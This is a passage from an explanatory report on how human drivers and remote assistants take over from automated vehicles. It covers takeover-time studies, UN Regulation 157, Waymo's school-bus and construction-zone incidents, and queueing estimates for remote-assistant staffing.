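Two extra seconds of warning helped, but drivers began to act about a second later, which left only about one more second for the maneuver itself. They had more time left after their first action than the manual drivers who saw the crash 5 seconds ahead, yet they maneuvered more violently. This suggests that they lacked knowledge of the surrounding traffic as well as time, since the manual drivers had been building up that knowledge for the whole drive.

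The samples in this comparison were small, especially the five manual drivers in the 5-second group, one of whom had started to move before the crash was visible. But the difference in acceleration was large and statistically significant at both warning times.

Other simulator experiments also find that drivers respond physically soon after a takeover request, typically looking at the road within a second and touching the wheel after about 1.5 to 1.8 seconds. *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)* tested 60 drivers aged 20 to 76 to find when they had regained full mental as well as physical control. Heavily distracted drivers tended to switch the automation off several seconds before they first checked a mirror or the speedometer, so they were legally and physically in charge of the car before they had checked its surroundings.

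### How long drivers take

A Level 3 car may return control in an emergency, but it may also do so because it's about to leave the highway, which can be predicted well in advance. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers without time pressure. In a simulator, 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system while traveling at 70 mph in normal motorway conditions. Requests to take over came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds.

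Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over from the automated system, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton argue that designers should plan for this whole range instead of the average. They also warn against using warning times from emergency studies for routine handovers. A driver given only 7 seconds to take over might swerve or brake sharply, which is acceptable if it avoids a crash but creates a hazard on an otherwise quiet road.

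The driver who took 25.7 seconds had not been told to hurry, and might have been able to take over in five. But the finding does count against any design that assumes people will respond immediately to a request that isn't urgent.

The largest summary of this research is by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out what made the difference, they compared conditions within the same experiments:

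| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the deadline | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Having eyes closed beforehand (few experiments) | 1.19 s slower |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | 0.29 s slower |
| Getting a takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
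| Hearing the request instead of only seeing it (few experiments) | 1.41 s faster |

Using a handheld device delays a takeover much more than a visual task alone, apparently because drivers take longer to move their arms back to the wheel than their eyes back to the road. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent, and suggest that a mounted screen might be safer. They found no consistent effect of age, possibly because older drivers compensate by being more cautious.

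Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, most plausibly because they use it to check mirrors and settle into position. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that designers should not aim for a low average takeover time, since a fast takeover may only mean that the situation was frightening.

Drivers need a minimum amount of time to take over, however. In an experiment summarized by iMotions, a company that sells research software, drivers were watching a video when the automation switched off ahead of a hazard. Few of those with 2 seconds got past it safely, while most of those with 5 or 8 seconds did. Getting past a hazard safely is a better measure of success than touching a pedal.

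### A time budget in meters

A time budget is the time between a takeover request and the moment the car reaches its limit, such as an obstacle or the end of the lane markings. For judging whether a budget is long enough, the slowest drivers matter more than the average one.

Suppose a car is traveling at 30 meters per second, which is 108 km/h or 67 mph. Takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a curve with a long tail of slow responses. Half of drivers take over within 2.5 seconds, and the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time is 0.5. The share of drivers who take longer than a budget of t seconds is then

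1 − Φ(ln(t/2.5)/0.5),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For t = 7 the expression in brackets is 2.06, which gives 2%. For t = 4 it is 0.94, which gives 17%.

A driver who takes over at the last instant will still hit an obstacle, because braking hard at 7 m/s² from this speed takes about 64 meters. The last column of the table therefore counts drivers who respond too late to stop, assuming the car holds its speed until they act.

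| Time budget | Distance covered | Drivers who have not taken over by the end | Drivers too late to stop in front of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 120 m | 17% | 72% |
| 7 s | 210 m | 2% | 9% |
| 10 s | 300 m | 0.3% | 1% |

The typical driver in this example takes over after 75 meters, which is before the obstacle with any of these budgets. With a 4-second budget, however, that driver can't stop in time and would have to steer around it. To give 7 seconds of warning, the car has to detect the problem from 210 meters away, whatever the weather. No sensor can give that much warning of something that falls off a truck 50 meters ahead.

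The percentages are sensitive to the assumptions about slow drivers. If the logarithmic standard deviation were 0.7 instead of 0.5, with the same median, 7% of drivers would miss a 7-second deadline.

The example also ignores that people respond faster when they have less time. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton in which the average takeover time was 2.05 seconds for 4-second budgets and 3.04 seconds for 7-second ones. With those averages and the original spread, about 6% of drivers would miss the 4-second deadline and 3% would miss the 7-second one, a much smaller gap than in the original example. But hurried drivers braked and swerved hardest in Gold's simulator, so responding faster replaces some of the danger of being late with the danger of handling the car badly.

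### The ten-second rule

The main international rule for Level 3 cars is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version, which came into force in January 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the limit is now 130 km/h.

If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must begin a minimum risk maneuver, usually a controlled stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before doing so, unless the car or the automated system has a severe failure. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving and must intensify the warning within 4 seconds of the request. It must also switch off any built-in screen that the driver was using for something other than driving, but it can't switch off a phone.

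At 30 m/s the car travels 300 meters in 10 seconds, and at the maximum 130 km/h it travels about 360. In the invented example, only 0.3% of drivers would take longer than 10 seconds to take over. Even they would not necessarily crash, because the car would begin stopping on its own. This is the most important difference between the regulation and many of the experiments, in which the car did nothing unless the driver acted.

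The road ahead may not stay clear for the full 10 seconds. For events known in advance, such as a highway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to be able to stop before reaching them. For unexpected events, such as roadworks or a load falling from a truck, it requests a takeover when it detects them. If a collision is imminent, the car must perform an emergency maneuver itself. The regulation defines an imminent collision as one that cannot be avoided by braking at less than 5 m/s².

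In Gold's scenario, a car traveling at 120 km/h that detects a crash 5 seconds ahead can stop by braking steadily at 3.3 m/s². The regulation would require a car that detected the crash to avoid it whether or not the driver responded. A system that complied would therefore spare drivers most of the sudden emergencies that researchers have tested them on. The remaining risk lies mainly in situations that the car fails to recognize, because it issues no takeover request and the driver of a Level 3 car is allowed to look away from the road.

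Ten seconds is still a short time to recover situation awareness. It is well within the range of times that Eriksson and Stanton recorded for unhurried drivers. A driver who grabs the wheel after 3 seconds takes over responsibility from the car at that moment and loses the other 7, so the rule protects drivers who respond too quickly less than those who don't respond at all.

### Few Level 3 cars to take over from

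This research is well ahead of the market. Mercedes began offering its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in May 2022, and BMW followed with Personal Pilot in the 7 Series. Both companies have now dropped Level 3 from their refreshed models. According to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, the updated S-Class and EQS come without Drive Pilot, and Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, has admitted that the system arrived too early. Mercedes is working on a successor for speeds of up to 130 km/h but has given no date.

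BMW's head of research and development said in March 2026 that there wasn't enough demand to make Level 3 profitable, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). Stellantis shelved its Level 3 program in 2025. Carmakers in China and North America have said they still intend to pursue Level 3, but the current versions of the cars that introduced it are no longer sold with it in Germany or the United States.

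Buyers had good reasons to stay away. The German systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and for years worked only at up to 60 km/h in good weather. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that Drive Pilot in the United States worked on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. It cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware.

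The low speed limits made the product unattractive, but they made the takeover much easier. At 60 km/h a car can brake hard to a stop in about 20 meters, and it covers 167 meters in 10 seconds. A system that works at 130 km/h would be far more useful to its owner, but taking over safely would be much harder.

Both German companies are concentrating on more capable Level 2 systems. Mercedes' new one can change lanes, turn at intersections and respond to traffic lights in cities, and it should go on sale in Germany in the first half of 2027. According to S&P Global, the main legal difference is that the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving, whereas the driver remains responsible at Level 2.

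Carmakers are moving from a system that must warn the driver and stop if nobody responds to systems that leave the driver to spot errors. This shift is worrying for safety because it depends more on human vigilance, and the evidence for relying on that is poor. As these systems improve and handle more kinds of road, drivers will see fewer errors and probably get worse at catching them, though the total number of crashes may still fall, as it did in the signal detection example.

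### From simulators to real emergencies

Almost everything known about takeover times comes from simulators. Only 5 of the 129 experiments in Zhang's review used a real car, because researchers cannot ethically send inattentive people toward a real crash at 120 km/h. Simulator results therefore require caution, and some of the likely errors would make takeover times look too long while others would make them look too short.

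Zhang and colleagues suggest that people could be slower to respond in a simulator than on a road because they know they can't get hurt. On the other hand, they know that they are in an experiment and that something will probably happen. Many have also just practiced. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people took part in more than one condition, and a single earlier takeover makes people about a second faster. A real driver might get a first urgent request to take over after months of uneventful trips.

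The averages also leave out any participant who never responded, because there was no takeover time to record, which makes the reported average too low. The experiments also miss many of the people most likely to fail. Gold's drivers were BMW employees with an average age of under 28. They had been in the automated car for about 15 minutes, and none were asleep, drunk or at the end of a night shift.

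Zhang and colleagues conclude that the direction of the effects may carry over to real roads, but that the exact times may not. This seems right, since holding a phone probably slows people down in a car as well as in a simulator, but 2.72 seconds is unlikely to be the correct average for real emergencies. Victor's test-track experiment used a real car and found a failure that a study of takeover times would largely have missed, because many of the drivers who crashed were already watching the road.

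Small experiments are even less informative about rare failures. If 30 drivers all take over in time, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that fewer than 1 driver in 1,000 fails, researchers would need to test about 3,000 drivers in the same kind of emergency without a single failure. Zhang's review covered 4,556 people in total, spread across hundreds of conditions. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to use their results to estimate the likelihood of a crash or to recommend a safe time budget.

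## Answering a vehicle's call for help

Unlike a driver who takes over a Level 3 car from the driver's seat, a remote assistant knows only what the car's cameras show.

A request goes through five steps, and each can fail:

1. The software detects that it doesn't know what to do. If it is wrong but confident, it sends no request and the car drives on.
2. The car slows, stops or continues cautiously while it waits. It may stop in a dangerous place, or not stop at all. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo acknowledged that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane.
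3. The car sends the assistant video and a question. The connection may drop, a truck or the sun's glare may hide the important detail, or the question may leave out something that matters.
4. The assistant works out what is happening and replies. They may misread the scene, or answer before they have looked properly.
5. The software checks the reply against its own sensor data and either acts on it or rejects it. It may accept a wrong reply, or reject a correct one and leave the car stuck.

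After Waymo cars appeared to stop in intersections and traffic lanes during a power outage in San Francisco, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he did not know what Waymo's system does while a car waits for help. He would class the system as Level 4 if the car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, rather than simply pausing. Smith has campaigned for four years for SAE's standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

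The assistant also perceives less of the scene than a driver would. Koopman says that remote staff can't tell which direction a sound comes from or feel the car bump and shake, and that video can be poor at night. Waymo's assistants reply within seconds on average, but Koopman estimates that an assistant might need 45 seconds or a minute to catch up with a chaotic scene. Both figures can be right if most requests are simple, but a fast average is little evidence of how well assistants handle the difficult ones.

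### Latency

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked companies for their latency, the delay between an event at the vehicle and its appearance on a remote screen, or between a remote command and its arrival. It published these one-way figures, in milliseconds:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centers | 150 | No figure |
| Waymo, overseas centers | 250 | No figure |
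| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Nuro | 200 | No figure |
| Motional | 300 from car to assistant, 80 back | No figure |
| Zoox | No figure | 333 |
| Aurora | No figure | No figure |
| Tesla | No figure | No figure |

Delays like these are a serious problem for a remote driver. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car covers 1.3 meters at 10 mph, 4 meters at 30 mph and almost 9 meters at 65 mph. The driver reacts to an old picture, and the command then takes time to reach the car. Someone who turns the wheel and sees no effect may turn it further, and then has to correct the overshoot. Tesla's missing delay figure matters most because its staff can drive cars remotely, though its 10 mph limit keeps the distances short.

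Latency matters far less when an assistant is advising a stopped car, because the car doesn't move while it waits and the assistant needs seconds to look at the scene, understand it and choose an answer. If the delay is the same in both directions, working from the Philippines instead of Michigan adds about 0.2 seconds to Waymo's round-trip delay. If an assistant takes 5 seconds to reply, the scene has much more time to change during those seconds than during the network delay.

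If every millisecond counts when a car needs guidance in a dangerous situation, as Markey's office argues, an assistant will be too slow wherever they work, and the software has to handle the emergency itself.

Long interruptions are a more realistic worry. Several companies told the office that their cars typically pull over if they can't communicate with an assistant in time. The office rightly objects that this assumes the car can pull over without the guidance it was waiting for.

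### The school bus in Austin

On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The road has no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way, in daylight and clear weather, was the first vehicle to stop.

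The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described what followed in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No." The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

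The software had correctly stopped the vehicle before the assistant replied. The vehicle would presumably have stayed there if the assistant had answered "Yes," but the assistant's actual reply led it to commit a traffic violation.

The NTSB has not explained why the assistant got it wrong. Markey's office asked whether the assistant lacked a US driver's license or saw outdated information because of a slow connection. Both seem unlikely for someone in Michigan, since Waymo requires all its assistants to hold a license and its connection to US centers is faster.

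The traffic is a more plausible explanation, although this is a guess. Four vehicles had passed the bus before the assistant replied, and someone watching them might have assumed its signals were off. A yes-or-no question also leaves no obvious way to answer "I can't tell."

The NTSB's account was still preliminary in September 2026, and no final report appears to have followed. The investigation began in January and could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. That would put the final report in early 2027.

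### The recall had a different cause

Waymo had already recalled its software because its cars were passing school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The fault didn't depend on a wrong answer from an assistant.

Waymo's cars have features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. After the new release, the software sometimes classified a car yielding to a school bus as being in the way, and the car started moving while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and said the fault had caused no collisions. It updated every affected car between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on December 10. The recall report does not mention remote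 assistants.

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on December 11, 13 and 19, as well as the one on January 12. The NTSB has tied the January 12 violation to an assistant's answer, but the published accounts of the December violations do not show whether an assistant was involved.

A software update that stops cars from moving off by mistake can't prevent an assistant from giving a wrong answer. It could lead to more wrong answers if a car that would previously have driven on now waits and sends a question. Waymo has not said whether this happened.

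In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether an earlier recall had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA will try to determine their causes, so it is not yet clear how many involved a software fault and how many involved an assistant. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) includes the Austin case in its account of the school bus problem, but mistakenly places the car behind the bus.

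Waymo told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer vacation, when few school buses run.

### A red light in San Francisco

According to Koopman, an assistant in San Francisco also appears to have told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the intersection, which led to a mishap involving a vehicle that had the right of way. Koopman uses the case to argue that people whose input can cause a crash are in some sense driving.

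Koopman's undated description closely matches a crash that Waymo reported to NHTSA in January 2024. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6981* (2024) reproduces Waymo's account. The car had stopped at an intersection and began to move while its light was still red. It detected a moped crossing from the side and braked to a stop. The rider braked too, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the car. The car and the moped did not touch, and nobody reported an injury.

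Waymo's report does not mention a remote assistant, so Koopman's account is the only evidence for the wrong answer. The details suggest that the two describe the same event. If they do, the software accepted a wrong answer about the light but still braked for the moped.

Waymo said it was reporting the crash because a passenger had said the moped might be damaged. Without that remark, the case might never have become public. An assistant's mistake can easily be missing from crash statistics, as this one would have been if the moped had arrived ten seconds later.

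### Whether the software can reject a wrong answer

Zoox told Markey's office that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk," and the other companies gave similar assurances.

This is plausible when the software can check the advice itself. If an assistant suggests a path through a parked van, the sensors will detect the van. The San Francisco car braked for a moped after entering the intersection on red.

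A car is much less likely to catch a remote assistant's mistake when the question is one its software could not settle. If the car can't tell whether a school bus has its signals on and the assistant wrongly answers "No," it has little to check that answer against. Driving past the bus may also look safe to the car's sensors, because the road is clear until a child steps into it.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much a "No" should change the software's estimate. Suppose that before sending the question the software gives a probability *p* that the signals are active, and that the assistant answers wrongly with probability *e*, whichever answer is correct. The probability that the signals are active after a "No" is

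*pe* / [*pe* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)].

In an invented example, *p* = 60% and *e* = 2%. In 1,000 such calls, the signals are active 600 times, and the assistant wrongly answers "No" in 12 of them. The signals are off in the other 400, and the assistant correctly answers "No" in 392. Of the 404 "No" answers, 12 are wrong, so a "No" lowers the probability that the signals are active from 60% to about 3%. The table also shows the results for a less reliable assistant and for a much higher starting probability.

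| Software's estimate before the call | After a "No," if assistants err 2% of the time | After a "No," if they err 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 14% |
| 95% | 28% | 68% |

Software that initially estimates a 60% chance that the signals are active will usually accept the answer it receives as final. It should override a "No" only if it was already nearly certain that they were active, and then it had less need to ask. The NTSB's account does not include the software's estimate in Austin.

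Even 3% may be too high. If passing a bus with active signals is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the probability that the signals are active is below about 1%. To lower that probability from 60% to 1%, the assistant's error rate would have to be below roughly 0.7%, or 1 in 150. Waiting also does fairly little harm in this case, since the bus will soon drive away. A company could therefore program its cars to stay put after a single "No," or to get a second person's answer before going.

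The example probably overstates the assistant's reliability. The relevant error rate is the one for scenes that confused the software, not the assistant's average over all calls, many of which are trivial. A person looking through the same cameras faces the same glare and the same parked truck. If the picture misleads both the assistant and the software, the assistant's agreement adds much less evidence than the formula implies.

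The software's ability to reject advice still protects against advice that would cause an obvious collision. But the companies' assurance is too broad. It also covers cases in which the software requested help because it could not determine the answer itself.

### When no call comes

An assistant can't correct a mistake that the software hasn't detected. Unless a rider reports a problem, Waymo's assistants depend on the software to alert them. Koopman attributes many robotaxi incidents to software that failed to alert an assistant, and mentions two companies whose robotaxis have driven into wet concrete in construction zones with markings unlike those in their training data.

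The most serious case Koopman discusses is from October 2023, when a robotaxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian. The software then moved the car to make the scene safer, without accounting for the woman trapped underneath. The car dragged her and seriously injured her further. Koopman notes that the car moved without waiting for remote help. He doesn't say whether it had already asked for help, but a person who had seen her under the car would surely have told it to stay where it was.

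Waymo's problems with freeway construction zones show how a fleet can repeat the same mistake. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described these entries:

- On April 11, one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix. Five more did the same on April 19.
- On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

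CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes a similar trip in May. The passenger, Elliot Slade, said he could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. He thought he and his fiancée were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighborhood. Slade easily recognized the danger, so this case seems to have been hard for the software but easy for a person.

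Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. The new software recognizes freeway construction zones better and slows down when the car may be in one. Waymo also made changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" after a car enters a zone. The recall report doesn't explain what that means, or show whether an assistant was involved in any of the 13 entries.

More help after a car has entered a work zone is useful but late. At 65 mph, a car that waits 5 seconds for an answer without slowing down travels about 145 meters, which could take it well past the first workers. Waymo's other changes, which identify planned closures in advance, are likely to help more because the car doesn't have to recognize every work zone on its own.

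The changes were not enough. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard," as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports. Waymo said the construction zone entries caused no injuries or collisions.

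The DMV will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows it has corrected the problems. Waymo says it will meanwhile continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. The reports of the November incidents do not show whether any of the cars contacted an assistant. If they didn't, hiring more assistants wouldn't have prevented the entries. A safety driver might have, because they can act without a request.

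### After the car has stopped

Assistants make some of their hardest decisions after the driving has gone wrong. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road between two vehicles. The Waymo, which was traveling at 17 mph, braked and stopped in its lane almost immediately after hitting her. The girl fell, then got up and walked to the curb with minor injuries.

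Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). According to Waymo's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The assistant's work began after the collision. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), also preliminary, describes how an assistant in Novi contacted 911 and later directed the car to the curb farther up the street, where it stayed until the police came. Moving the car cleared the lane, and the girl was no longer in front of it. But the same instruction would have been dangerous in the Cruise case. Before moving a car after a crash, an assistant has to know where everyone is, including anyone under the car. NHTSA is examining both the car's driving before the impact and Waymo's response afterward.

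A car that stops without crashing can also leave the assistant with a difficult choice. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examine what happens after a car reaches a minimal risk condition, a stage they argue regulations and earlier research have largely neglected. They list nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, including a power failure, a lost radio connection, flash ice and a passenger interfering with the car. They then consider whether a remote operator should leave the car where it is, return it to traffic or have it limp to a better place.

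A minimal risk condition is the least dangerous state the car could reach, which may still be dangerous. A car that has stopped in a highway lane should usually move to the shoulder if it can. But it might swerve because of the fault that stopped it, lose its connection halfway, or surprise other drivers by moving. A car that has already reached the shoulder may be safer staying there, even if it has recovered, because leaving would mean rejoining fast traffic.

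Suppose a stopped car has a risk *r* per minute that something hits it, help will take *t* minutes to arrive, and moving the car carries a one-time risk *m*. If both risks are small, moving the car is safer than waiting when *r* × *t* is greater than *m*.

| Where the car is | Risk per minute | Risk of staying 30 minutes | Risk of moving | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a highway lane | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.1%, to reach the shoulder | Move |
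| On the shoulder | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.003% | 0.1%, to rejoin traffic | Stay |

If a tow truck could reach the car in the highway lane within 10 minutes, moving the car would no longer be safer than waiting. An assistant who spends several minutes working this out also adds to the risk. In practice, nobody can give the assistant reliable values for *r* and *m*, and much of the evidence about the car's condition comes from the system that has just failed.

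The safer option may still be too dangerous. If the company's limit in this example were 0.05%, both options for the car in the highway lane would exceed it. Kröger and Brettin describe this as a choice between two unacceptable options and warn that it could create legal problems.

To explore these decisions, they drew "scenario trees" for five of their reasons, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. Each tree follows a stop through yes-or-no questions to different outcomes. In most of the cases they examined, the car could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or outside its design conditions. Many of the sequences ended with the car temporarily back on the road, sometimes with a partly defective driving system, which gave the operator more to be responsible for.

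The study can help a company identify decisions it should plan for, but it has no data on how often they arise or how well operators make them. It also covers only privately owned cars. Robotaxi companies have more experience with these situations, and Kröger and Brettin would like them to share it.

One suggestion is that if a car can't stop on a certain road with an acceptable level of risk, that road should perhaps be outside its operational design domain. Keeping the car off such roads would spare the assistant an impossible choice. It would also be expensive, because a company that applied the rule strictly might have to avoid many bridges, tunnels and highways without shoulders.

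## Few operators for many vehicles

About 70 Waymo remote assistants share a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, and each takes whichever request comes next. This works well on an ordinary day, because the cars rarely need help and need it for unrelated reasons. It can fail badly when a single event, such as a power cut, gives hundreds of cars the same problem within an hour.

### How many vehicles one person can serve

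Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a way to measure this in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). Fan-out is the number of similar robots that one person can operate at once. It depends on the neglect time, NT, which is how long a robot works usefully without attention, and the interaction time, IT, which is how long the person then spends on it:

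fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT

A car that needs one minute of help every two hours has a neglect time of 119 minutes and an interaction time of 1 minute, so one person could in theory serve 120 such cars.

The interaction time includes the time it takes to switch between robots. An assistant who has just guided a car around a delivery truck in Phoenix may next see an intersection in San Francisco, and has to work out where the car is, what it is trying to do and what is happening around it. Koopman estimated that this would take 45 seconds or a minute in a chaotic scene. If catching up added 45 seconds to every one-minute answer, fan-out would fall from 120 to about 69. Someone who watched a single car all day would avoid most of this delay, but the car would need no help for nearly all of that time.

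Fan-out is an upper limit on how many cars one operator can serve. One person can serve 120 cars only if each request starts just as the last one ends. Real requests overlap, so a company that staffed to the limit would leave some cars waiting.

### The chance of having to wait

Telephone companies faced the same problem a century ago, when callers needed a free line or a free switchboard operator. A. K. Erlang, a mathematician at the Copenhagen Telephone Company, published formulas for it in 1917. The formulas start from the offered load, *a*, which is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the average length of a request in hours. This equals the average number of assistants busy with requests.

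Every company refused to tell Senator Markey how often its cars request help, so the request rates here are invented. If each of 3,000 vehicles sends a request every two hours, assistants receive 1,500 requests an hour. If each request takes one minute to handle, an average of 1,500 × 1/60 = 25 of the 70 assistants are busy.

The Erlang C formula gives the chance that a new request finds all *c* assistants busy and has to wait. If

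X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a),

then

chance of waiting = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + X).

X represents the situations in which everyone is busy, and the other terms represent those in which at least one assistant is free. The average wait is the chance of waiting multiplied by the average length of a request and divided by (c − a). With 70 assistants and one-minute requests, the results are:

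| How often each vehicle sends a request | Offered load | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 hours | 25 | Less than 1 in a trillion | None |
| Every 60 minutes | 50 | 0.5% | 0.01 s |
| Every 50 minutes | 60 | 15% | 0.9 s |
| Every 46 minutes | 65 | 44% | 5 s |
| Every 43.5 minutes | 69 | 86% | 52 s |

The number of requests can double from its ordinary level and almost nobody notices. But when the load rises by 6%, from 65 to 69, the average wait becomes ten times as long. A company's fleet could therefore grow for months with no sign of trouble before delays suddenly increase.

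Sharing assistants across the whole fleet makes waiting much less likely. Suppose the offered load is 50 and the company splits its 70 assistants into seven teams of ten, each with a seventh of the vehicles. The chance of waiting rises from 0.5% to 24%, because an idle assistant on one team can't take requests from another team's vehicles. Waymo's pool is probably less flexible than the example assumes. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the system matches a request only with an assistant certified for that type, so fewer than 70 people may be able to answer any particular request.

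Companies also adjust their staffing. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its shifts. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can bring in more people, move work to another center or make fewer robotaxis available.

### Reported staffing ratios

The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 workers per vehicle. Cruise told CNBC that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Both figures can be true because the newspaper's figure covered all operations staff.

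China's transport ministry called for at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis in its trial guidelines of December 2023. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, told investors in 2025 that it was aiming for one remote assistant for every 30 vehicles by the end of that year.

| Company or rule | Date | Vehicles per remote worker |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese trial guidelines | December 2023 | At most 3 |
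| Cruise | November 2023 | 15 to 20 |
| Pony.ai | 2025 | 30 (target) |
| Waymo | February 2026 | About 43 |

Pony.ai's target is ten times the limit in the guidelines, so the two figures probably refer to different jobs. We can't tell much about safety from the ratio of vehicles to operators unless we also know how often the cars need help.

Cruise is the only company whose fan-out can be roughly estimated. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, wrote in November 2023 that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2–4% of the time. That implies a fan-out of 25 to 50, so an assistant with 15 to 20 cars would have been busy 30% to 80% of the time.

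By the same arithmetic, if all 3,000 of Waymo's vehicles were on the road, 70 assistants could not keep up once the cars needed help more than about 2.3% of the time. Waymo's assistants reply within seconds on average, so its cars presumably need less help than that on a normal day. Waymo treats its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although the fleet size and the number of assistants on duty appear in the same letter.

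### One cause, many requests

Erlang C assumes that requests are independent, so one car's need for help doesn't make another car more likely to need it. This is reasonable for blocked pickup lanes in different cities, but wrong for a power cut, a flood or a large crowd, when cars need help at the same time for the same reason.

Suppose a power cut affects 500 of the 3,000 vehicles, and each affected vehicle sends a request every five minutes. These 500 produce 6,000 requests an hour, and the other 2,500 vehicles produce their usual 1,250. The 70 assistants can answer 4,200 of these 7,250 requests, so the backlog initially grows by about 3,050 an hour. The offered load is now about 121. Erlang C gives no answer when the load exceeds the number of assistants, because under its assumptions the queue would grow forever.

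A real queue would level off, because a car that is waiting at one intersection can't send a request from the next. If each affected car drives for five minutes between requests, the queue stops growing once the wait reaches about four minutes. By then, about 250 of the 500 cars are stopped at any moment. Unless the company gives them priority, about 100 cars in other cities, where the traffic lights work, are also waiting for an answer.

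The company would need at least 121 assistants to keep up with the original number of requests. If its engineers could instead eliminate half of the requests from the affected cars, the total would fall to 4,250 an hour, almost exactly what 70 assistants can handle. Halving those requests is much easier at short notice than finding 51 more trained assistants on a Saturday evening.

### The San Francisco blackout

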